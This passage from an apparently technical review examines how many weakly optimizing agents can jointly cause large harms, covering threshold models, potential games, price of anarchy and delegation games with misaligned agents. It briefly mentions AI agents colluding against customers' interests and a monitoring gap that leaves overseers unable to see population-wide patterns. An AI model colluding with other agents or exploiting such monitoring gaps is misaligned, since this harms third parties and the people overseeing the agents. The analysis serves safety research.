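The protection weakens because the factors multiply across agents. A quantilizer that picks from the top half at most doubles the probability of any one of its actions, but fifty independent agents can make a given combination of actions up to 2<sup>50</sup> (about a million billion) times as likely. The total exceeds 100 in only about 2 of 100,000 runs if all fifty agents choose completely at random, but in all but about 2 of 100,000 if they all pick from the top half, even though none of the individual actions is unusual.

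Manheim's claim therefore holds in this model, although individual limits do lower the total and are sometimes enough. They don't guarantee safety, because the safe limit for each agent is *T* divided by the number of agents, so somebody has to know both numbers and lower the limit whenever another agent joins. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends hard limits on how often each agent may act and how much it may consume, but notes that it is difficult to determine where to set them.

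### Harm to third parties

Under Manheim's definitions, a failure is something that damages an agent's own goal, so harm to people outside the group of agents does not count. Two sellers whose programs keep prices high have not failed by this standard, although their customers pay more. The paper mentions collusion mainly to point out that the five failure modes can prevent it from benefiting the colluders.

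*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures first by what people want from the system as a whole. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. The paper separately lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, such as private information and network effects.

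*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that the categories also need different remedies. Agents that miscoordinate fail to achieve their own objectives, so shared standards and better error handling can help. Agents in conflict or collusion may be achieving theirs, and better communication could make collusion easier.

Hammond and colleagues find Manheim's focus on overoptimization helpful for some risk factors but not all. Their driving experiment illustrates one that it misses. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Pairs of untrained models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the trained pairs failed in 31 of 40. The trained models failed because they had learned incompatible conventions, although both had the goal of letting the vehicle through and neither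 had overoptimized a proxy.

Sorting by goals also has a disadvantage, because it separates cases with the same mechanism. Fifty agents who together cross a hidden limit count as miscoordinating if they share a goal, but fifty selfish fishers who do the same count as being in conflict. The total crosses the limit in the same way in both cases, so Manheim's grouping is more useful for studying whether weak optimizers add up to a strong one.

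### More than two parties

Most of Manheim's examples involve only two parties. In the 2018 post he wrote that he could not find a failure specific to three or more parties, and the 2019 paper says some may exist. The paper leaves out agents that manipulate others indirectly and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system.

Later work on larger groups focuses more on how similar the agents are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents that share a base model or tools may fail together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch.

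The threshold model shows how much correlation between agents' errors could matter. Suppose fifty agents aim for 1.9 each but miss by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total exceeds 100 about 8% of the time. If all fifty make the same error, the total exceeds 100 about 42% of the time. The average total is 95 in both cases, so measuring average pressure would not reveal the difference.

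Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by who could prevent them. One organization may govern all the agents, several organizations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. One problem they list is a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an organization sees everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they belong to. Each agent in the threshold model has a similarly limited view. A single owner of all fifty agents could add up their metrics and stop them when the total reaches 100. Fifty separate owners would need a shared monitoring system, and there may be nobody to run one on the open internet.

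The number of optimizers can itself be hard to determine. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones, for instance to inflate its reputation. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. An apparent crowd of weak optimizers may therefore include some strong ones operating under many names.

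### Feedback and accumulation

Manheim deliberately leaves out how other factors make metric failures worse. His example is a program that predicts more crime in areas with large minority populations. Police then patrol those areas more and record more crime there, and learning from the new records reinforces the program's predictions. A classification that treats each failure separately cannot show how quickly such an error grows.

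Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Manheim mentions this case under the catastrophic threshold, but the price rose because two simple rules kept driving each other's prices up, not because a total passed a hidden limit. The case fits better under the risk factor that Hammond and colleagues call "destabilising dynamics", which covers feedback loops among systems that adapt to one another.

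Small effects can also accumulate over time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes four categories of risk for systems built from several AI components:

- errors that spread from one agent to the next;
- harmful group behaviour by agents that are each safe;
- unclear responsibility among several providers;
- minor changes by a long-running agent that together take the system outside the range that was assessed.

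The last of these is the threshold model with one agent instead of fifty. An agent that makes fifty changes of 2.1 each also ends at 105, and a reviewer who checks each change separately would see nothing unusual.

### How often and how badly

The classification gives no probabilities or magnitudes for its five modes. The threshold model shows that a small increase can cause a large loss, but *T* could be any number, and the model doesn't indicate how close real systems are to such limits. The failures Manheim knew of in 2019 had caused little disruption, but he predicted that the problems would inevitably get worse as systems became more complex and more common.

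Hammond and colleagues are more optimistic about agents with the same goal, because they expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse with greater capability, because they arise from the agents' objectives. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently", through unreliability, from agents that fail "competently", by pursuing their own goals in ways that cause problems for the group.

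Some later classifications include experiments. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define 15 risks and simulate each one with groups of language-model agents. Their framework gives every agent a utility function and the system a separate objective, so an outcome can count as a failure even when every agent does well. In one simulation, agents compete for cheap computing time and can pay a fee for a guaranteed place. The researchers vary the fee and measure how often a few agents monopolize the cheap tier. Another risk, competitive overuse of a limited resource, is close to Manheim's threshold.

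Such simulations measure how often failures occur under conditions the researchers chose, which may differ from those in real deployments. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) calls for research that connects local interaction rules to population-wide outcomes, which a list of failure types does not do. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the empirical evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems as limited.

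## Shared resources and markets: when many optimizers act like one

Selfish fishers may overfish even when they know exactly what will happen. Game theorists can often work out how much the fishers will overfish, because some games with many optimizers have the same solution as a problem with only one.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined this class, called potential games, in 1996. A potential game has a single function of all the agents' choices, called the potential. Whenever one agent alone changes its choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. An agent that improves its own payoff therefore also raises the potential, even if it doesn't know the potential exists. If the number of possible choices is finite, agents who take turns improving their payoffs must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, because the potential cannot rise forever.

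The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. Because defecting always saves a prisoner one year, the number of defectors serves as a potential. The two prisoners behave exactly like a single optimizer that maximizes the number of defectors, although neither prisoner cares about that number.

In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asks the same question about a market with a few sellers. A monopolist maximizes profit, and selfish sellers in a competitive market together act as if they were maximizing social welfare. Slade derives the conditions under which an oligopoly acts as if it were maximizing a "fictitious" objective. Under those conditions, an outsider who saw only the sellers' behaviour could not distinguish it from that of a single optimizer.

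### One game in full

Suppose *N* agents share something, and each chooses an amount *x*<sub>i</sub> of it to use. The total is *X*. Every unit returns 1 − *X*, so heavier use by the group makes each unit worth less. The payoff of agent *i* is

*x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *X*)

If the agent uses slightly more, it earns 1 − *X* on the extra amount but lowers the return on the *x*<sub>i</sub> it was already using. Its payoff therefore rises at the rate 1 − *X* − *x*<sub>i</sub>, and it stops when *x*<sub>i</sub> = 1 − *X*. The same holds for every agent, so all of them choose the same amount. Adding up over *N* agents gives *X* = *N*(1 − *X*), or

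*X* = *N*/(*N* + 1)

A single agent uses 0.5. Two agents use a third each, and ten use one eleventh each, for a total of 0.91.

The potential of this game is

Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> − Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>² − Σ<sub>pairs</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>

When *x*<sub>i</sub> rises, this expression also changes at the rate 1 − *X* − *x*<sub>i</sub>, as a potential must. For example, suppose two agents each use 0.25, which maximizes their combined payoff. If the first raises its use to 0.375, its payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.141, and the potential rises by the same 0.016. The second agent's payoff drops by 0.031, so their combined payoff falls.

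Total payoff looks almost the same as the potential, except that it subtracts each pair's product twice:

Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> − Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>² − 2 Σ<sub>pairs</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>

The product *x*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> is the amount that agents *i* and *j* each lose because the other is present. Total payoff includes both losses, but the potential includes only one, because each agent responds only to the crowding it suffers and not to the crowding it causes. The two expressions are identical for *N* = 1, where there are no pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the potential omits 45 of the 90 losses.

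### The same equations as a fishery and as a market

Cornes and Hartley (2000) point out that an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and the total of all agents' choices, both with open-access resources and in markets of this kind. The same game can therefore describe either one.

| Number of agents | Total use *X* | Total payoff (fishery) | Total surplus (market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
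| 2 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.496 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Best possible | | 0.250 | 0.500 |

In the fishery, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the number of boats an agent sends out, in suitable units, and 1 − *X* is the catch per boat. The goal is the total catch. A single owner achieves the largest possible catch. Ten users together send out almost twice as many boats and catch a third as much, so distortion, measured as the shortfall from the largest possible catch, rises from zero to 0.167. Many weak optimizers do worse than one strong one here, although none of them makes a mistake.

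In the market, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the quantity seller *i* offers, the price is 1 − *X*, and production costs nothing. The goal is now total surplus, the value of the goods to buyers minus the cost of making them. With one seller, the seller earns 0.25 and buyers get goods worth 0.125 more to them than they pay. With ten, the sellers together earn only 0.083, but the buyers' gain rises to 0.413. The distortion falls from 0.125 to 0.004, which means that many weak optimizers do better on this goal than one does.

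In both the fishery and the market, dividing control pushes total use up from 0.5 towards 1. This is harmful if the ideal total is 0.5 and helpful if it is 1. For the sellers, the market is equivalent to the fishery, because their profits fall exactly as the catch does. Whether the group has failed depends on whether buyers' interests are counted.

The potential makes the comparison more exact. When all agents choose the same amount, it equals

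(1/*N*) × total payoff + (1 − 1/*N*) × total surplus

A lone seller therefore maximizes profit. Ten sellers act like one optimizer whose objective is one tenth profit and nine tenths surplus, and with very many sellers the objective is almost entirely surplus. These are Slade's three cases. Ten fishers act like the same optimizer, but nine tenths of its objective is then a quantity that benefits nobody, because a fishery with this payoff has no buyers who gain when the catch per boat falls.

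The ideal total can also lie in between. If each unit sold causes pollution that costs outsiders 0.2, the best total is 0.8, which is what four sellers produce. One seller produces too little and ten produce too much. Mason and Polasky (1997), in *The Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons*, study firms that draw on a common resource and sell what they take in an imperfectly competitive market, so both effects occur at once. Adding firms raises costs and lowers prices, so welfare may rise or fall. A single firm is best only under special conditions, and the best number of firms usually changes over time.

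### Groups that never settle

The shared-resource game has a potential function because its coupling is symmetric. For any two agents, an extra unit from one lowers the return on the other's units by the same amount, whichever agent adds it. When agents affect each other in opposite ways, there may be no potential function.

Matching Pennies is the standard example of a game with no potential. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both start with heads, the second player gains 2 by switching to tails, and the first then gains 2 by switching to tails as well. The second gains another 2 by switching back to heads, and then so does the first, which returns both to where they began. A potential would rise by 2 at each of the four moves, so it would need two values, 8 apart, for the same position. Since this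 is impossible, the pair cannot be modeled as a single optimizer.

If an auditor who can check one of two accounts takes turns with a fraudster who can use one of them, and the goal is to catch fraud, the auditor succeeds after each of its own moves and fails after each of the fraudster's. Because the distortion depends on when it is measured, comparing it with the distortion from a single optimizer requires averaging over time.

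Matching Pennies has a Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal odds, but many learning rules do not find it. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows how to split a game into a potential part, a "harmonic" part and a part that does not affect anyone's incentives. Matching Pennies has no potential part. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) proves that in purely harmonic games, a broad family of learning rules keeps returning the players close to where they started.

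Most games are part harmonic and part potential. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measure the mixture on a scale from 0, for a harmonic game such as Matching Pennies, to 1, for a potential game such as the prisoner's dilemma. They generated a million games with random payoffs for each number of agents and actions they studied, and ran a common learning rule on games across the scale. Learning rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6.

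The average score fell as they added agents or actions. This is only limited evidence that larger groups are generally less like a single optimizer. The computation needed for the score grows so quickly that their larger settings had only three or four agents, and real payoffs are not random. The shared-resource game, for instance, has an exact potential for any number of agents. Bichler and colleagues also scored several economic games. Learning converged in ordinary auctions and in contests where a higher bid buys a larger share of the prize, but not in an auction where everybody pays their bid and only the highest bidder wins.

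A game can avoid cycles without having an exact potential. In *Priority Coordination Games* (2026), agents choose priority levels and their payoffs depend on rank. Every move that benefits an agent raises its level, so the sum of all levels rises until no agent can gain by moving. This rules out cycles, even though the increase in the sum doesn't match the size of the agent's gain. Cycles can still occur if agents also switch between levels that are equally good for them.

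Conversely, agents can cycle in a game that has a potential if they all move at once. For example, suppose three agents in the shared-resource game start at zero. Each sees an unused resource, so its best choice is to use 0.5, and together they use 1.5. Each then sees the other two using a total of 1, which leaves it no profit, so all three drop back to zero and the cycle repeats. If they took turns, they would settle at 0.25 each. The comparison with a single optimizer is therefore safest when agents adjust one at a time or in small steps.

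### The price of anarchy

If a group does settle into an equilibrium, the price of anarchy measures its loss. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) defines it as the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the value of the best possible outcome. This ratio is at most 1 for payoffs and at least 1 for costs. If it is near 1, central control would do little to improve the outcome.

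For the fishery, the ratio is 4*N*/(*N* + 1)². It is 0.33 for ten users and 0.04 for a hundred, and approaches zero as more join. For the market, it is 0.75 with one seller and 0.99 with ten. The price of anarchy depends on the chosen objective, as Roughgarden and Tardos stress, so it gives no basis for deciding whose goal should count.

It is mainly used to give guarantees for a whole class of games. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2012) considers sellers who choose quantities and may have different costs. If the price falls linearly as supply grows, and no seller's marginal cost falls as it produces more, any equilibrium achieves at least two thirds of the best possible surplus. This is the best guarantee that holds for any number of sellers. For a single seller, the guarantee is three quarters, so the worst case is worse with many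 sellers than with one.

They give an example with the same price, 1 − *X*, and ten sellers. One seller has no costs, and the other nine have costs of about 0.30 per unit. In equilibrium, the zero-cost seller supplies a third of a unit, and the other nine together supply another third. Total surplus is 0.346, or 69% of the maximum. A single owner of all ten would use only the zero-cost seller, and total surplus would be 0.375, or 75% of the maximum. So the market's advantage from having many sellers depends on the sellers having similar costs.

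The potential explains why the expensive sellers get so much of the business. It equals total surplus minus half the sum of the squared quantities. That sum is smaller when output is spread over many sellers, so the group acts like an optimizer that gives up some surplus to spread production around, even to sellers who waste resources.

The loss from sharing a resource can be bounded. Roughgarden and Tardos describe two roads to the same town. The first always takes an hour. The second takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the first. Everybody takes the second road, and everybody needs an hour. If half of them took the first road instead, the average would fall to 45 minutes, the lowest possible. The average travel time when drivers choose for themselves is therefore 4/3 of the best achievable, and this ratio can be no higher in any road network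 where delay grows linearly with traffic. Unlike the fishers, who can keep adding boats, each driver makes only one trip.

Steeper effects remove this protection. If the second road takes *x*<sup>10</sup> hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. The ratio is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. A hidden threshold like the one in Manheim's model is an extreme case of a steep effect.

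Some games have several equilibria, and a group can get stuck in a bad one. In another example from Roughgarden and Tardos, users split the cost of whichever connection they share. Suppose ten households can choose between a connection that costs 10 and one that costs 1.01. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 1. A household that switched alone would pay 1.01, so nobody switches, and the group spends about ten times what it needs to. This game also has a potential, and its best point by far is the one where everyone uses the cheap connection. A strong optimizer that controlled all ten choices would find that point, but households that switch one at a time may not. They resemble a single optimizer that can change only one thing at a time.

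### What the fishery and the market leave out

The fixed number of agents is one simplification. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) describes a fishery that anyone can enter at a cost. The total catch stays the same, so each newcomer only takes a share from the others. If the catch is worth 100 and entering costs 5, people keep joining until there are twenty of them, each earning 5 and paying 5. One fisher alone would have kept 95. The incentives therefore determine how many people fish, and a rule that limits each person's use would not address that.

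The model also assumes that the agents know their payoffs exactly. Suppose instead that they all believe each unit returns 1.2 − *X* when it really returns 1 − *X*. A single owner would use 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the total payoff would fall only from 0.25 to 0.24. Ten agents with the same belief would use 1.09 in total, and their combined payoff would fall from 0.083 to −0.099. They would probably notice the losses and cut back, but until then the error lowers their combined payoff by about eighteen times as much as it lowers the single owner's.

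The model has only one shared quantity, so every agent affects every other equally. If the ten fishers were split into pairs on five separate lakes, each lake would yield 0.222 and the loss would be 11% instead of 67%. The damage depends on how many agents share each resource, which may be far fewer than the total. Real markets have more complicated links, such as sellers who supply other sellers.

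The individual agents have no proxy error. Each fisher cares only about its own catch and measures it perfectly, so the distortion comes entirely from the coupling between fishers. Agents whose own objectives are slightly wrong have a second source of distortion, which would remain even if each had a lake to itself.

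## Delegated agents with slightly wrong objectives

When two digital assistants arrange a meeting for their owners, each may have a slightly wrong idea of what its owner wants, and the two may also get in each other's way. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model both problems together in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*.

In a delegation game, each of *n* principals leaves all decisions to its own agent. The agents' choices together produce an outcome, which gives agent *i* a payoff *u*<sub>i</sub> and its principal a payoff *û*<sub>i</sub>. The agents respond only to their own payoffs, but outcomes are judged by the principals' payoffs, so the agents' game is a proxy for the principals' game. Welfare is the average payoff, and distortion is the principals' maximum possible welfare minus the welfare they actually get.

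### Two cars and two passengers

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn or 2 for the beachfront, minus 3 or 2 respectively if both cars choose the same road. Sourbut and colleagues give the passengers somewhat different tastes:

| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
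|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. They average 3, although they would average 4 if they split up. The passengers average 2.5, when they could have averaged 5.

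Better cooperation between the cars might not help the passengers much, because the cars average a payoff of 4 whichever way they split up, while the passengers average 3 one way and 5 the other. Correcting the first car's objective alone, by giving it its passenger's payoffs, would be enough. It would then take the beachfront while the second car took the autobahn, which is the best outcome for both passengers. Correcting only the second car's objective would achieve little, because the first car would still take the autobahn and the second passenger gets 3 on either road.

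### Four measures

*Individual alignment* (IA) measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. The raw payoffs are not comparable, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten, or adding a constant, would not change any of its choices. Sourbut and colleagues therefore shift each player's payoffs to a common centre and divide them by their magnitude, *m*<sub>i</sub> for an agent and *m̂*<sub>i</sub> for a principal. Then

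IA<sub>i</sub> = 1 − ½ × (distance between the two sets of rescaled payoffs)

IA is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. If the distance is the largest difference in any outcome, IA is 1/3 for the first car and 5/6 for the second.

*Individual capability* (IC) is the share of the available payoff that an agent obtains, given what the others do:

IC<sub>i</sub> = (payoff obtained − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

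When the second car is on the autobahn, the first can get 3 or 2. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it averages 2.5 and its capability is 0.5.

*Collective alignment* (CA) compares each agent with an imaginary agent that wants to maximize the average payoff of all the agents. It is 1 minus the average distance from that imaginary agent, with more weight on agents whose payoffs have a larger magnitude. For the cars it is 1/3. Low collective alignment limits what even perfect cooperation can achieve. The cars would average 6 if each could have the autobahn to itself, but the best average they can achieve together is 4. With the distance used here, this gap is at most the agents' average magnitude times 1 − CA. For the cars this bound is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap.

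*Collective capability* (CC) measures how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents secure. Let *w*\* be the agents' best possible average payoff, *w*<sub>0</sub> their average in the worst equilibrium, and *w*<sub>ε</sub> the worst average they could settle at given their actual individual capabilities. With a collective capability of CC, they average at least

*w*<sub>ε</sub> + CC × (*w*\* − *w*<sub>0</sub>)

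For perfectly capable cars, *w*<sub>ε</sub> and *w*<sub>0</sub> are both 3 and *w*\* is 4, so a CC of 0.5 guarantees an average of 3.5. The definition does not specify how the agents cooperate, whether through promises, communication or rules. The price of anarchy expresses the loss *w*\* − *w*<sub>0</sub> as a ratio.

### A bound on the principals' loss

The main theorem puts an upper limit on distortion:

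distortion ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *m̂*<sub>i</sub>(1 − IA<sub>i</sub>) + *r*\* × [(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*<sub>0</sub>)] + *R*

The sum accounts for misaligned objectives and gives more weight to principals with more at stake. *K* depends on the distance measure, and is 1 when distance is the largest difference in any outcome. Inside the square brackets, *w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>ε</sub> is the loss from individual mistakes, and the other part is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor *r*\* converts both from the agents' payoff units to the principals' scale. *R* corrects for error that may arise from using one conversion rate for every pair. With a suitable *r*\*, *R* is zero if the ratio *m̂*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub> is the same for all pairs or if all agents have identical preferences.

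Both cars' payoffs have a magnitude of 3, while the passengers' have magnitudes of 1 and 3. If the cars are perfectly capable individually but do not cooperate, and *r*\* is 2/3, the theorem gives:

| Source of loss | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|
| Misaligned objectives | 2.33 |
| Individual mistakes | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 0.67 |
| Mismatched scales | 0.67 |
| Total | 3.67 |

The actual distortion is 2.5. The worst outcome, with both cars on the beachfront, would give the passengers a loss of only 3.5, so the bound doesn't exclude any outcome in this case.

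Mismatched payoff scales can harm principals even when their agents are perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative. Suppose two agents choose together between one outcome that gives their principals 10 and 0 and another that gives them 0 and 4. If the second agent's payoffs are five times its principal's, its preferences are still perfectly aligned, but the agents' payoffs are 10 and 0 for the first outcome and 0 and 20 for the second. Agents that cooperate perfectly choose the second outcome because its total is higher, and their principals average 2 instead of 5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment, capability and cooperation guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

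*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) finds a similar problem in ordinary games. Rescaling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged but can change both the total welfare at those equilibria and the highest possible total. The paper argues that the welfare lost to decentralization therefore cannot be fully understood without some way to compare one player's payoffs with another's.

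Misalignment enters the theorem as a weighted average, which is the important feature when there are many weak optimizers. If every principal's payoffs have magnitude 1 and every agent has alignment 0.95, the misalignment term is 0.2*K, whether there are two pairs or a thousand. If instead one agent in a thousand is completely misaligned and the rest are perfectly aligned, the term is only 0.004*K.

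However, *K* may grow with the number of agents. If distance is the root-mean-square difference over all outcomes, *K* can be as large as the square root of the number of outcomes. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 outcomes, so *K* can reach 32 and the term can rise from 0.2 to 6.4, more than six times the typical size of a payoff. *K* can be this large because an agent can agree with its principal about nearly every outcome and still disagree strongly about the one that occurs.

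### Perfect agents with poor results

Principals can do badly even when each has perfect control of its agent. Lemma 2 in the paper proves this with a prisoner's dilemma between two agents whose payoffs are exactly their principals'. Each gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Both therefore defect, and their principals lose 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs. Other payoffs can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%. The ten fishers in the shared-resource game are a milder case, in which the whole loss comes from the cooperation term.

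Agents with almost identical preferences can do just as badly. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim compensation. Both receive roughly the lower claim, with a small bonus for whoever made it. Both want the claims to be high, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum.

Lemma 5 concerns small individual mistakes. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. If both choose A, each gets 1, and this is the only equilibrium. If one chooses B, the other gets 0.01 from A, 0.0099 from B and nothing from C. When both choose B, each gets 99% of the most it could have got given the other's choice, so each has an individual capability of 0.99. But each gets only 0.0099, instead of the 1 it would have got if both had chosen A. For any positive rate of error, however small, there is a game in which a similarly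 large loss can occur.

Many games are safer. Sourbut and colleagues call a game robust if every combination of slightly mistaken choices the agents could settle on is within a distance *Δ* of a true equilibrium. The loss from mistakes is at most 2*Δ* times the average range of the agents' payoffs. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and *Δ* is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.04. This limit does not depend directly on the number of agents, although *Δ* may grow as more agents join. In the car example, small mistakes do no harm. As long as either car has a capability of at least 0.8, the worst result is still that both take the autobahn, and a car that takes the beachfront by mistake raises the cars' average.

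### Experiments with random games

To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures at a time while holding the other three at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. For each game they averaged the principals' welfare over every outcome consistent with the agents' capabilities. Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate fairly easily in such small games.

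Further experiments used games with 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, set the fixed measures to values between 0 and 1, and generated 10 games per step. The relationships held, but the bounds became looser in larger games and at lower values of the fixed measures. Another set of 100,000 simulated games confirmed that principals can lose welfare through mismatched scales alone.

They also tried to estimate the measures from limited data in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer who sees agents at only one level of capability never sees the better or worse results they might have achieved. Separating individual from collective capability also requires watching the agents act both alone and together.

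These experiments give little evidence about weak and strong optimizers. They vary the number of outcomes but do not compare few agents with many. The payoffs are random, so similar outcomes have unrelated payoffs. In a fishery, by contrast, one more boat usually changes the catch only slightly. Real institutions also have rules and histories that random games lack. Because the results are averages, they could hide rare disasters like the one in Lemma 5.

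### When small errors add up

The theorem takes the agents' level of cooperation as given, so it does not show whether wrong objectives make cooperation harder. Konda, Chandan and Marden (2022), in *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium*, study how agents with slightly wrong objectives respond to one another. All *n* agents are supposed to serve the same goal, but each measures it with a relative error of up to *β*. At each step, a randomly chosen agent switches to whatever looks best by its own measure. Since the measures differ, the agents may keep switching forever. The paper therefore looks at the average welfare over the set of states in which the process ends up. This average is at least a share

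(*λ* − 4*βn*)/*μ*

of the best possible welfare, where *λ* and *μ* are constants that depend on the game. For robots that spread out to monitor an area, *λ* is 1 and *μ* is 2. Without errors, the guarantee is half of the best possible welfare. With errors of 1%, it falls to 0.3 for ten robots and to zero for 25.

This formula includes the number of agents because the proof adds up every agent's worst possible error. Konda and colleagues call the bound conservative, since errors in most natural games would not all be as harmful as possible. A team of 25 robots may therefore still achieve something even though its guarantee is zero.

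Small errors can still add up to a large loss. Suppose fifty agents share a project worth 100, and each can add 1.9 to its value at no cost. Each agent overrates the project by 1% when it does not contribute and underrates it by 1% when it does. When nobody else contributes, an agent values the project at 101 if it stays out and at about 100.9 if it contributes. Staying out looks better no matter how many others contribute, so nobody contributes, and the project stays at 100 instead of reaching 195.

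A strong optimizer that made all fifty choices itself, with errors no larger than 1%, would get at least 98% of the best value. Full contribution is worth 95 more than none, a difference far larger than the strong optimizer's error. Each weak optimizer compares two totals that differ by only 1.9, so its error decides its choice. The result is less extreme if the agents' errors differ in direction. If half the agents had the opposite error, that half would contribute, and the project would be worth 147.5.

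In this example, each agent has an individual alignment of about 0.98, and the misalignment term in Sourbut and colleagues' theorem is only about 4, but the loss is 95. Nearly all the loss is in the cooperation term. By its own measure, every agent would much prefer that everyone contributed, but none gains by contributing. The small errors in their objectives have turned a shared goal into a prisoner's dilemma. Low average misalignment therefore doesn't guarantee low distortion, even though the theorem has separate terms for misalignment and cooperation.

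The errors do so much damage because they apply to the whole project, which is much larger than any agent's contribution. An agent that measured only its own contribution, with the same 1% error, would always contribute. This difference may also explain why misjudgments do less harm in road traffic, where each driver misjudges only their own travel time. *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games* (2016) considers drivers who overestimate delays by up to a share *β*. An earlier bound, which the paper improves on, limits total travel time to (1 + *β*)/(1 − *μ*) times the best possible, and does not depend on the number of drivers. When delay grows linearly with traffic, *μ* is 1/4, so the bound is 4/3 without errors and 1.47 with errors of 10%.

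Drivers may also have different biases. *Playing the Wrong Game* (2014) bounds the travel time of each type of driver using only that type's own bias and the structure of the road network, so careful drivers are partly protected from other people's errors. Both papers assume that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. *Playing the Wrong Game* leaves open whether the same analysis works for a limited number of agents with noticeable individual effects.

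### Several agents for one principal

Delegation games give each principal one agent, whereas recent work on one principal with several agents gives more support for dividing a job among agents. *ALIGN* (2026) compares one agent that draws a fixed number of candidate answers with several agents that together draw the same number. It proves that for any way of using the single agent, some way of using several comparable agents is at least as good for the principal in equilibrium. The guarantee requires that the agents' interests are not opposed to the principal's, because opposed agents may submit answers that undermine the principal's objective.

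Differences between the agents' errors can also help. Suppose a user cares equally about price and quality, and has one agent that cares only about price and another that cares only about quality. Both are misaligned, but the average of their objectives is exactly the user's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that if some weighted average of the agents' objectives is close to the user's, competition between the agents can give the user results comparable to those of a perfectly aligned agent. It also reports tests on film recommendations and ethical judgments, in which variations of one prompt were used to produce many objectives from language models. Weighted averages of these objectives came close to a given user's even when no single objective did. As with searchers that share a metric, adding agents helps only if their errors differ.

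Principals in delegation games also cannot act, but real principals can change how they pay their agents. In *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026), principals cooperate by basing each one's payment to an agent on the others' results as well as its own. With enough identical principals, the combined results reveal the agent's action fairly accurately, so the principals can induce the best action with very little payment and keep nearly all of the resulting welfare. They gain nothing from cooperating if each can pay the agent only a fixed share of its own results.

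## Selection on a metric without intent to game it

The agents in delegation games try to raise their payoffs, even if those payoffs are slightly wrong. A population can also move towards a metric that none of its members tries to raise, if newcomers copy the members who score well on it.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates this process in a community of 100 competing laboratories. The metric is the number of publications, and the goal is reliable knowledge. No laboratory cheats, and none changes its methods to publish more.

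### How the laboratories work

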